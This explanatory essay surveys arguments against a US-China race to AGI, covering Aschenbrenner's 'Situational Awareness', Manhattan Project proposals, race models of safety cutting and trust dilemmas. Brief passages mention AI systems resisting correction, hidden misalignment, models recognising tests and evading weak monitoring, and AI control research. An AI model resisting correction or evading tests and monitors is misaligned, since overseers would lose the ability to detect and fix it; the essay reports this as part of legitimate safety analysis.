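# The Case Against Racing to AGI: Safety Researchers on Security Framing and Manhattan Project Proposals

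## What do proponents of an AI race and an AGI Manhattan Project propose?

Since 2024, a number of AI executives, former AI researchers and government advisers have urged the United States to build advanced artificial intelligence before China does. The most ambitious of them want a national crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Others want private companies to build it with government help, above all by keeping the best computer chips out of China. Their opponents, many of whom work on AI safety, think that a race would make a catastrophe more likely and that even the winner might regret it.

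### The basic terms

The goal of the race is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that ASI might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. Many writers expect the step from AGI to ASI to be quick, because an AI system that matched the best engineers could help design a better system, which could then help design an even better one. This feedback loop is usually called an intelligence explosion.

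American officials now use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The phrase therefore does not imply ASI when it appears in a federal document.

A system is aligned if it acts as its designers or users intend. Much safety research starts from the fear that a very capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop such a system.

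Proponents of racing believe that AGI or ASI would give its owner a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. According to Katzke and Futerman, this would require a jump in military capability that happens too fast for rivals to match or interrupt and that defeats their nuclear deterrents. If AI spread gradually through economies and armies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could develop their own and keep rough parity.

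### From a forecast to a government project

Much of the present debate goes back to June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published a book-length essay online. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems smarter than people. According to the forum post *Former OpenAI Superalignment Researcher*, OpenAI fired him that April for allegedly leaking company secrets, but he disputes this account. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject his conclusions but note that the essay has reportedly influenced American policy circles.

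Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, argues from trends in AI progress. The computing power behind leading models grows about threefold a year, and better algorithms contribute about as much again. Together they produce a roughly tenfold gain each year, not counting the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to carry out long tasks. He writes that such gains took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in four years, and that another jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of AGI copies could then automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, so that superintelligence would arrive before 2030.

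Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the 2027 date rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Expectations have since moved closer to Aschenbrenner's. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, reported that many people expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a lead in software could become military dominance. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. He puts coalition losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks superintelligence might compress a century of military invention into less than a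 decade, so a lead of one to three years could produce an equally lopsided result. Such a lead might even cancel nuclear deterrence, with better sensors finding submarines, swarms of tiny drones sabotaging nuclear forces from within, and robot factories producing thousands of missile interceptors. These predictions are extrapolation, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how far practical frictions would slow progress.

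*IV. The Project* predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI programme by 2027 or 2028, after a late and sudden change of mood like the one in March 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending trillions of dollars on it. The researchers need not become government employees. The arrangement could be something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of the government, the cloud providers and the AI labs, which would "voluntarily" merge (quotation marks in the original). A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

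He thinks companies cannot do this alone, for several reasons. Chinese intelligence could steal a private lab's algorithms and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, almost at will. He also regards the technology as the most powerful weapon ever built and thinks no chief executive should have sole command of it, whereas constitutions, courts and military norms have a long record of restraining armed force. Commercial rivalry might also push the labs to drop safety work when it mattered most.

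Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", which is only partly true of what he wrote. He also calls the Project the only sane option and argues that if it is coming anyway, it should come early. Katzke and Futerman count him among the advocates of a race, which seems fair.

The plan also calls for a close alliance of democracies to pool their resources, as Churchill and Roosevelt did for the atomic bomb in the Quebec Agreement. The allies would then offer all other countries a deal similar to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects would share in the peaceful benefits, and the allies would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. China would get this offer once it was clear that the United States would win. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty before that point "fanciful" because,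 if a few months' lead could be decisive, either side would have too much to gain from secretly racing ahead.

His closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, calls this outlook "AGI Realism" and gives it three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "We need to not screw it up". By the third, he means that the dangers, including loss of control, are real but manageable. He contrasts AGI Realism with two other camps. In his view, the "doomers" call for unworkable pauses and ignore the authoritarian threat, while the "e/accs" (effective accelerationists) want speed and deny the risks.

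### A congressional commission and a coalition of democracies

Five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal to Congress. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) calls on lawmakers to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

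The recommendation asks Congress to give the executive branch funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asks that the secretary of defense give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets the Pentagon move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. It includes no budget figure or provision for alignment research. The Commission's idea of AGI is unusually demanding and close to ASI, since it includes surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. The Commission lists the recommendation in its *Recommendations* under competition in emerging technologies, alongside measures on biotechnology, quantum computing and humanoid robots.

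The forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes* repeats commissioner Jacob Helberg's reasoning, given to Reuters, that countries that are first to exploit periods of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had published his own version a month earlier in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He calls it an "entente strategy" and describes it as his current guess at the best way forward. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share in the benefits of AI to any country that supports it (the carrot),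 until the remaining adversaries find it better to stop competing. Success could bring an "eternal 1991", named after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

Amodei has since restated the plan with firmer limits in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He opposes all sales of chips, chip-making tools and data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and wants to forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens. He does not consider himself a supporter of racing as such. In an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, he told Schneider that he still worries about a close race between the United States and China, because nothing would then restrain either country. He sees export controls as a way to prevent this.

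### How much the proposals ask of the state

Public debate often conflates these ideas. The most modest aim is a general technological lead over China. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that this was still the dominant view in American politics, and that a country can pursue such a lead without racing to ASI.

A public-private race goes further, with companies building AGI or ASI as fast as they can while the government removes obstacles for them and holds rivals back. Amodei's coalition is close to this, as is the position of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 he stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. On the federal website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government likewise announces a race that America intends to win.

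A full AGI Manhattan Project would be a crash programme that the state both funds and directs. The Commission used the name, but the measures it listed are contracts and purchasing priorities for private firms. Aschenbrenner's joint venture is closer because the government would be in charge, though he remarks that it would be unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. Such a project would face practical problems early. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), relying on today's supply chain could bring Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices into the project's own data centres, and moving production to the United States would take years.

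Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, had used the name earlier with a different aim. In 2023 he called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", in which the government would bring the leading labs together to share safety protocols, do alignment research in secure facilities and calm the arms race between companies. He wanted to apply the wartime project's scale and urgency to controlling AI, not to reaching AGI before China.

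### The race argument in four premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the reasoning that the more ambitious proposals share. A country races, in their sense, if its decisions about advanced AI serve mainly to reach AGI sooner than anyone else. It avoids rules that would slow its own developers, and it tries to slow everyone else's. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Building AGI, or some other very powerful form of AI, is feasible soon.
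2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing, or is likely to.

The argument needs all of these premises. If AGI is many decades away, there is no hurry. If it gives no decisive advantage, the loser can catch up later, and the contest is ordinary economic competition, which has no end point. If no rival intends to race, there is no urgency either. Aschenbrenner's evidence that a rival will race is mostly about what China could do. China can make chips that he estimates are two to three times worse value than Nvidia's, it added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and it could steal the algorithms it lacks. He expects China to race once its leaders understand the stakes.

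Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game with two players and invented payoffs to show why a state that accepts the premises would race. If neither races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each player does better by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race, and both end up with less than if neither had. In this game, known as a prisoner's dilemma, the result depends only on the order of the payoffs, and much of the disagreement between proponents and critics is about whether that order is right.

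Proponents can also give other reasons to move fast. If aligned AGI would cure diseases and make economies grow much faster, it is better to have it early. Alignment researchers may need more capable systems to study and to help with their research, in which case a slowdown would delay progress on alignment as well as the danger. And if an intelligence explosion happens, it could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

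The argument gets its force from the fear of an authoritarian regime that nobody could ever remove. Dictators have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, desert or rebel. Aschenbrenner points out that a robotic police force and army would do none of these things. AI could watch every citizen for signs of dissent, and the ruler would no longer have to fear a coup. Unlike past dictatorships, this one might never end. Aschenbrenner says that he does not know what the right values are, and he does not rest his case on the superiority of Western ones. He supports democracy because it allows a society to find and correct its mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would prevent. To explain why China in particular worries him, he cites its internment of a million Uyghurs, its crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and its existing state surveillance.

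Amodei shares this fear. He thinks that if only one country's military controlled powerful AI, other countries could resist it about as well as mice could resist humans, and he is not confident that nuclear weapons would protect them. The result could be a global totalitarian dictatorship. He would worry even if power were balanced between blocs, because each could still use AI to repress its own people so thoroughly that they could not revolt.

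### The critics and a divided safety community

Opponents include academics such as Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and people from the technology industry. Nusca (2025), in *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*, reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had joined Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in advising the United States against a government-backed AGI project. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's coalition strategy is against American security interests, regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical views. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an early forum post, bases its criticism on securitization theory, the study in international relations of how an issue comes to be treated as an existential threat that justifies exceptional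 measures.

Tegmark describes an AI safety community increasingly split between people who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and people who want no race at all. The first group believes that someone will build superintelligence regardless, and would rather that their own company or country did. Aschenbrenner came from safety research, and Amodei describes the dangers of AI at length. Both believe a comfortable lead would leave time to be careful at the critical moment, but their critics doubt that a country in a race would take that time.

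## Does racing reduce the time and care given to safety?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known account of why a country in a race might neglect safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, so each team has a reason to take slightly fewer than its rivals. The rivals do the same, and the cuts continue until no team gains by cutting further.

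### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team in the model has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how bad the team considers a rival's win. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

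Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Its expected payoff would then be about s − D, because it gets 1 if its AI works and 0 if it does not. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, which is (1 − e)s on average. It has no reason to overtake the leader as long as

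s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would do better by taking fewer precautions and winning.

Take a lead of D = 0.2, which is a fifth of what complete safety would cost the leader:

- If e = 1, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.
- If e = 0.4, it can afford 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.
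- If e = 0.2, it can afford complete safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

The teams have the same skills and technology in all three cases and differ only in their hostility, so talk that makes a rival's victory sound catastrophic can by itself shrink the safety margin. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

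The paper assumes that all teams have the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the second team's, so the leader has to worry about how badly that team wants to avoid losing. If the United States is ahead, how cautious it can be depends on how much China fears an American victory. American talk of dominating every rival is likely to increase that fear.

None of this establishes whether the hostility is justified. If Aschenbrenner is right that a Chinese victory could bring a permanent dictatorship, a value of e close to 1 may be accurate, and the thin margin results from a real conflict. Critics who blame the framing must also argue that it exaggerates the danger or provokes the rival. *Against Aschenbrenner* does argue that his narrative makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

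The model also assumes that safety precautions slow a team down. Some precautions might make up for the lost time, for instance by making a product more reliable, and no team would gain by dropping those. The model applies to those that don't, such as delaying a training run until researchers understand the previous AI system.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what they know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters a great deal compared with cutting corners. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

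| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in all three rows. (There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.)

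Teams are most careful when they know nothing about their position. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When all teams know each other's capabilities, even a very strong team takes less care over safety if another is close behind. But when enmity and µ are both low, this full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

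The result on the number of teams gives some support to Aschenbrenner's plan for a single national project, since merging the American labs would remove several competitors. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend mergers. But most of the benefit could disappear if a merger made the remaining rivals more hostile. With µ = 2 and full information, the chance of disaster is 45% for five teams with an enmity of 0.5 and 42% for two teams with an enmity of 1.

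Ten years later, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Its model has two states and includes luck. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. If one state is ahead by 0.2, its chance of winning is 55% when m = 1, 77% when m = 6 and 98% when m = 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the D/e rule applies again.

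Races generally become more dangerous as they become more decisive. If the outcome is mostly luck, a state gains little by giving up safety. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the main example, full information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer because a state that learns it is far behind competes less.

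Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters. In their model, a democracy still chooses less safety against an autocracy than it would against another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting. Risk also rises if the eventual loser can cause a disaster with its own tests, because each side then benefits less from its own caution and so takes less care.

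Their historical cases are weaker evidence. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 it had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. This shows that a mistaken fear of being behind can drive a race, but the case is meant to illustrate the model, and we can tell little from the number of missiles about how carefully either country built them.

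Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that unfounded excitement about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk needlessly, because states act on how decisive they believe a race to be. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of mere months might be decisive. A race like that would be the most dangerous kind, and if both governments believe him, they may behave as if they are in one even if he is wrong.

### Could a "healthy lead" pay for safety?

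Aschenbrenner accepts much of this reasoning. He agrees that both sides would abandon caution in a close race, and he proposes making the lead larger. *Situational Awareness* contrasts a two-month lead, which leaves no margin for safety, with a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years. He writes that the leader could use part of that longer lead to delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or to move a large share of its computing power to alignment research.

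This is sound in principle, since a bigger D leads to more safety under the D/e rule. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, also supports him up to a point, because in it a state that is behind and not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Problems arise when the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard is close behind.

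However, the lead has to be longer than the time safety takes. A six-month delay would leave 18 months of a two-year lead but turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit, and nobody knows whether six months would be enough. If each side thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader in the model can be completely safe only if its lead covers all the ground it would lose by doing so.

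It is also doubtful that the United States could keep a two-year lead, since Aschenbrenner himself thinks China could easily steal from the labs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that security will improve soon. They refer to a five-level security scale whose highest level would keep out the best-resourced states. Most observers put AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to raise them to four or five. Competitors can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers, which they can get through ordinary paid access.

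Racing may shrink the lead in another way, because an openly declared American crash programme could persuade China's leaders to race. The plan relies on an estimate of the lead made before China has responded.

Even if the United States had a lead over China, someone would have to decide to use it to slow down and work on safety. In a race between private companies, that lead is of little use to a chief executive whose nearest competitor is another American company, because a company that slows down alone loses its place. Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture would solve this problem by putting the government in charge, but a president and his security officials would then make the decision.

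Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed these officials would care about safety. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" and, in their judgement, has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also point to a drive in early 2025 to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who included most of the government's AI staff. A later administration might have other priorities, but on Aschenbrenner's timetable the government project would start under this one. A state that regards its rival as the existential threat may also not slow down even when well ahead.

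### What developers have done under competition

AI companies already compete, so their conduct offers a partial test of the theory that racing reduces the time and care given to safety. Several publish safety frameworks that specify the safeguards a model must have before it reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Some of these frameworks account for the possibility that rivals will not adopt similar safeguards.

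Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, the company may adjust its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

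Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in its 2025 versions. If a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

Each clause is reasonable for the company that wrote it, because holding back alone may protect nobody if others release the same dangerous capability. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful of them can lower the standard for the rest, much as the second team limits the leader in the model. The clauses show how companies expect competition to affect them, but they aren't evidence that any company has already cut its safeguards.

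OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team but disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that it never kept the pledge. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Competition may not be the only cause of the acceleration, because AI now does some of the development work.

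Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates it very unlikely that the company's current models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's case for safety therefore depends heavily on the models not having this misalignment. The report lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

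METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on the safeguards or the alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

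The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and they did not change any conclusions.

An assurance that depends on a model's limited abilities weakens as models become more capable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk from that summer's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

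Not all of this can fairly be blamed on competition, because methods for testing AI systems are immature and a developer with no rivals might also be unable to rule out misalignment. Competitors also sometimes accept the same outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But if the evidence for safety is this thin, the obvious remedy is to spend longer on it before building the next model, which is hardest for a company in a race.

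### Does safety research need faster progress?

Proponents can reply that a slowdown would hold back alignment research, which may need stronger systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this seriously, because findings about weak systems may not hold for strong ones and because leading developers have counted on AI to help with alignment. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more powerful systems. Google DeepMind hopes that AI will improve human oversight and perhaps replace it. These are good reasons not to stop AI progress forever, but they are much less helpful in deciding how fast it should go.

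Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main reply is that racing leaves less time for safety research on each generation of AI. If a race doubles the speed of development, each generation is in use for half as long before the next one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it for safety work. They therefore do less safety research at every level of capability, and less in total before AI reaches a dangerous level. This assumes that a race would not bring enough extra money and computing power for safety to make up for the lost time. It might bring some, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to direct most human and AI labour towards capabilities.

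Their other reply is that a developer gains little from knowing it should hold back a model if it would lose too much by doing so. They use a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI stays within the range it knows how to handle. Technical research widens that range, and tests show how close the developer is to its edge. When the tests show that the next model would fall outside the range, somebody has to hold that model back.

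A country that races weakens the safety research that proponents of racing rely on to make the race safe. Much current safety research is testing: looking for dangerous abilities, forecasting progress, and auditing models for hidden goals. Another line of research, called AI control, tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be misaligned, and most of its researchers accept that it will work only up to a certain level of capability.

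Some of the dangers are not technical. Laws, institutions and public debate take time to adjust, and better models will not speed them up much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that language models can improve political discussion, but they doubt that progress in machine learning could produce an agreement between the United States and China, or stop people from handing more and more decisions to machines because their competitors do.

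Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues for speed on different grounds. *Racing toward clarity*, her 2025 chapter for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argues that faster AGI development could strengthen strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues cite it among works that describe peaceful uses for AGI. Such systems could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone than human leaders to the emotions and misjudgements that lead to war.

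Those benefits would come only once AGI existed and worked as intended, while many of the dangers of a race come earlier, including an attack by a rival trying to avoid being left behind. Faster development would shorten the risky period, but it would also leave less time for safety work. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, clarity about who is ahead eases the race if the gap turns out to be wide, but leads both sides to cut back on safety if it turns out to be narrow.

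### The cost of secrecy

A race also gives developers a reason to hide their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly worry that this harms democracy, since the public cannot debate a technology or hold its makers to account without knowing what they are doing. Secrecy also hinders safety research, because outsiders cannot check claims without seeing the evidence.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic shared a great deal of private information on how far AI was speeding up its own research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, but other researchers could not examine most of the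 evidence themselves.

Anthropic's reason has some merit, because publishing the redacted material could have tightened the race if it helped competitors move faster. Proponents of a healthy lead need this kind of secrecy, and Aschenbrenner wants far more of it than the labs have now. But the security measures that keep out spies also keep out independent safety researchers and rivals who might otherwise copy a good precaution.

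Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. But they think each country would still have a reason to share whatever it learns about alignment, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI may be a harder case, because a method for making an AI system follow instructions can also make it more useful to a rival's army, whereas a permissive action link does not make a warhead more powerful.

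## Would racing be rational if superintelligence were decisive?

Most critics of racing dispute the premises of the case for it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the most important premises but reject the conclusion that states should race. They grant that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage to the first state to build it, and that governments understand this and want survival above all. On these assumptions, they argue, a state that races endangers itself. It would have to avoid a war with its rivals, then keep control of the superintelligence, and then stop the few people in command of it from destroying democracy at home.

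### Why a rival might attack

Nuclear-armed states are fairly safe from invasion because they can retaliate. The United States might win an all-out war with China, but it would not risk losing a major city to do so. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a surprise attack, so that neither side would gain by striking first. An ASI that could find and disable such weapons would end this protection. China and Russia would therefore have good reason to stop an American ASI project before it succeeded, because nothing could stop it afterwards.

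Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival could launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories rather than an all-out nuclear war, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps small nuclear ones. The attacker would be betting that the United States also wanted to keep the war small. That is a terrible bet, but a government that expected to lose its independence for good might prefer it to doing nothing. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since attacking in a war game has no real consequences for the players.

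Some proponents of racing have given rivals reason to worry. Amodei's "eternal 1991" may appeal to Washington, but Beijing could easily take it as a threat. Aschenbrenner wants the winner to promise never to use superintelligence offensively, but a state that could disarm everyone else could also break that promise without consequences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible when the leading state can't make such a promise credible.

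Better security would not solve the problem. If China can steal the project's work, the United States has little or no lead, but if China can't, an attack becomes more tempting. Moving the project to a few secure sites, as Aschenbrenner proposes, would also make it easier to destroy.

### Three ways to avoid the war

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the implications of ASI, if it could hide the project from them, or if they expected to win.

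If China's leaders have not grasped the importance of ASI, they have no reason to attack. But they are not racing either, and the race argument needs a rival that is racing or soon will be. Aschenbrenner expects China to race once its leaders understand the stakes, so he could argue for building up a lead before they do. But a crash programme would probably make them understand, and they would then discover that they were already behind. The head start would only postpone the danger of war, unless the United States finished before they noticed.

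Hiding the project would also be difficult. A rival could watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of well-known researchers. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, during wartime, when there were far fewer ways to spy on it. Companies already build enormous data centres for commercial purposes, so a rival might not know which of them housed the ASI project, but it could then suspect an innocent one.

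Finally, China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could win the race. But the race would then have to be very close, with both countries putting nearly everything into speed, and the US would lose the "healthy lead" that Aschenbrenner relies on to allow time for safety work. A proponent of racing therefore probably can't assume both a comfortable lead and a rival that feels no need to attack.

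Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a state is to lose control of ASI, but they argue that the risk is higher if ASI is decisive. A system that could defeat any army would be the worst kind to lose control of. It would probably also be harder to control, because a decisive advantage requires abrupt improvement, which would leave researchers little time to check whether methods that controlled one system still worked on the next. Since this argument doesn't establish how large the risk is, someone who thought it was tiny to begin with could accept the argument and still want to race.

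### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of superintelligence make the contest a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. If the contest were a prisoner's dilemma instead, a race might be unavoidable even if everyone would regret it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by changing the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to proponents of racing. The table shows the first and last versions of their game, Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, and another trust dilemma for illustration. It lists the payoffs for one state, and the other state faces the same ones.

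| Game | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races | Restraint pays if the rival's restraint is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, before revision | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | (never pays) |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after revision | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Illustrative trust dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |

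Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of a mutual race in their game from 2 to 1 because of its catastrophic risks. This changes nobody's choice, since racing alone (4) still beats mutual restraint (3). They then lower the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it still never does worse than restraint. Both choices give 3 if the rival holds back, and racing gives 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation would reduce the risks and might ease military tensions.

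So critics have to show that mutual restraint is better than racing alone, not just that a mutual race would be terrible. The war argument matters so much because it implies that even a state racing alone might be attacked.

The illustrative game shows how much trust restraint can require. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, because it gives 4 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if

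4p > 2 + p, or equivalently p > 2/3.

A government that is 60% sure its rival will hold back should race, since the expected value of restraint is 2.4 and that of racing is 2.6. At 75% it should hold back, since restraint is then worth 3 and racing 2.75. The rival faces the same calculation, so each government also has to guess how much the other trusts it. Two governments that both want restraint can end up racing because neither is sure the other trusts it enough to hold back.

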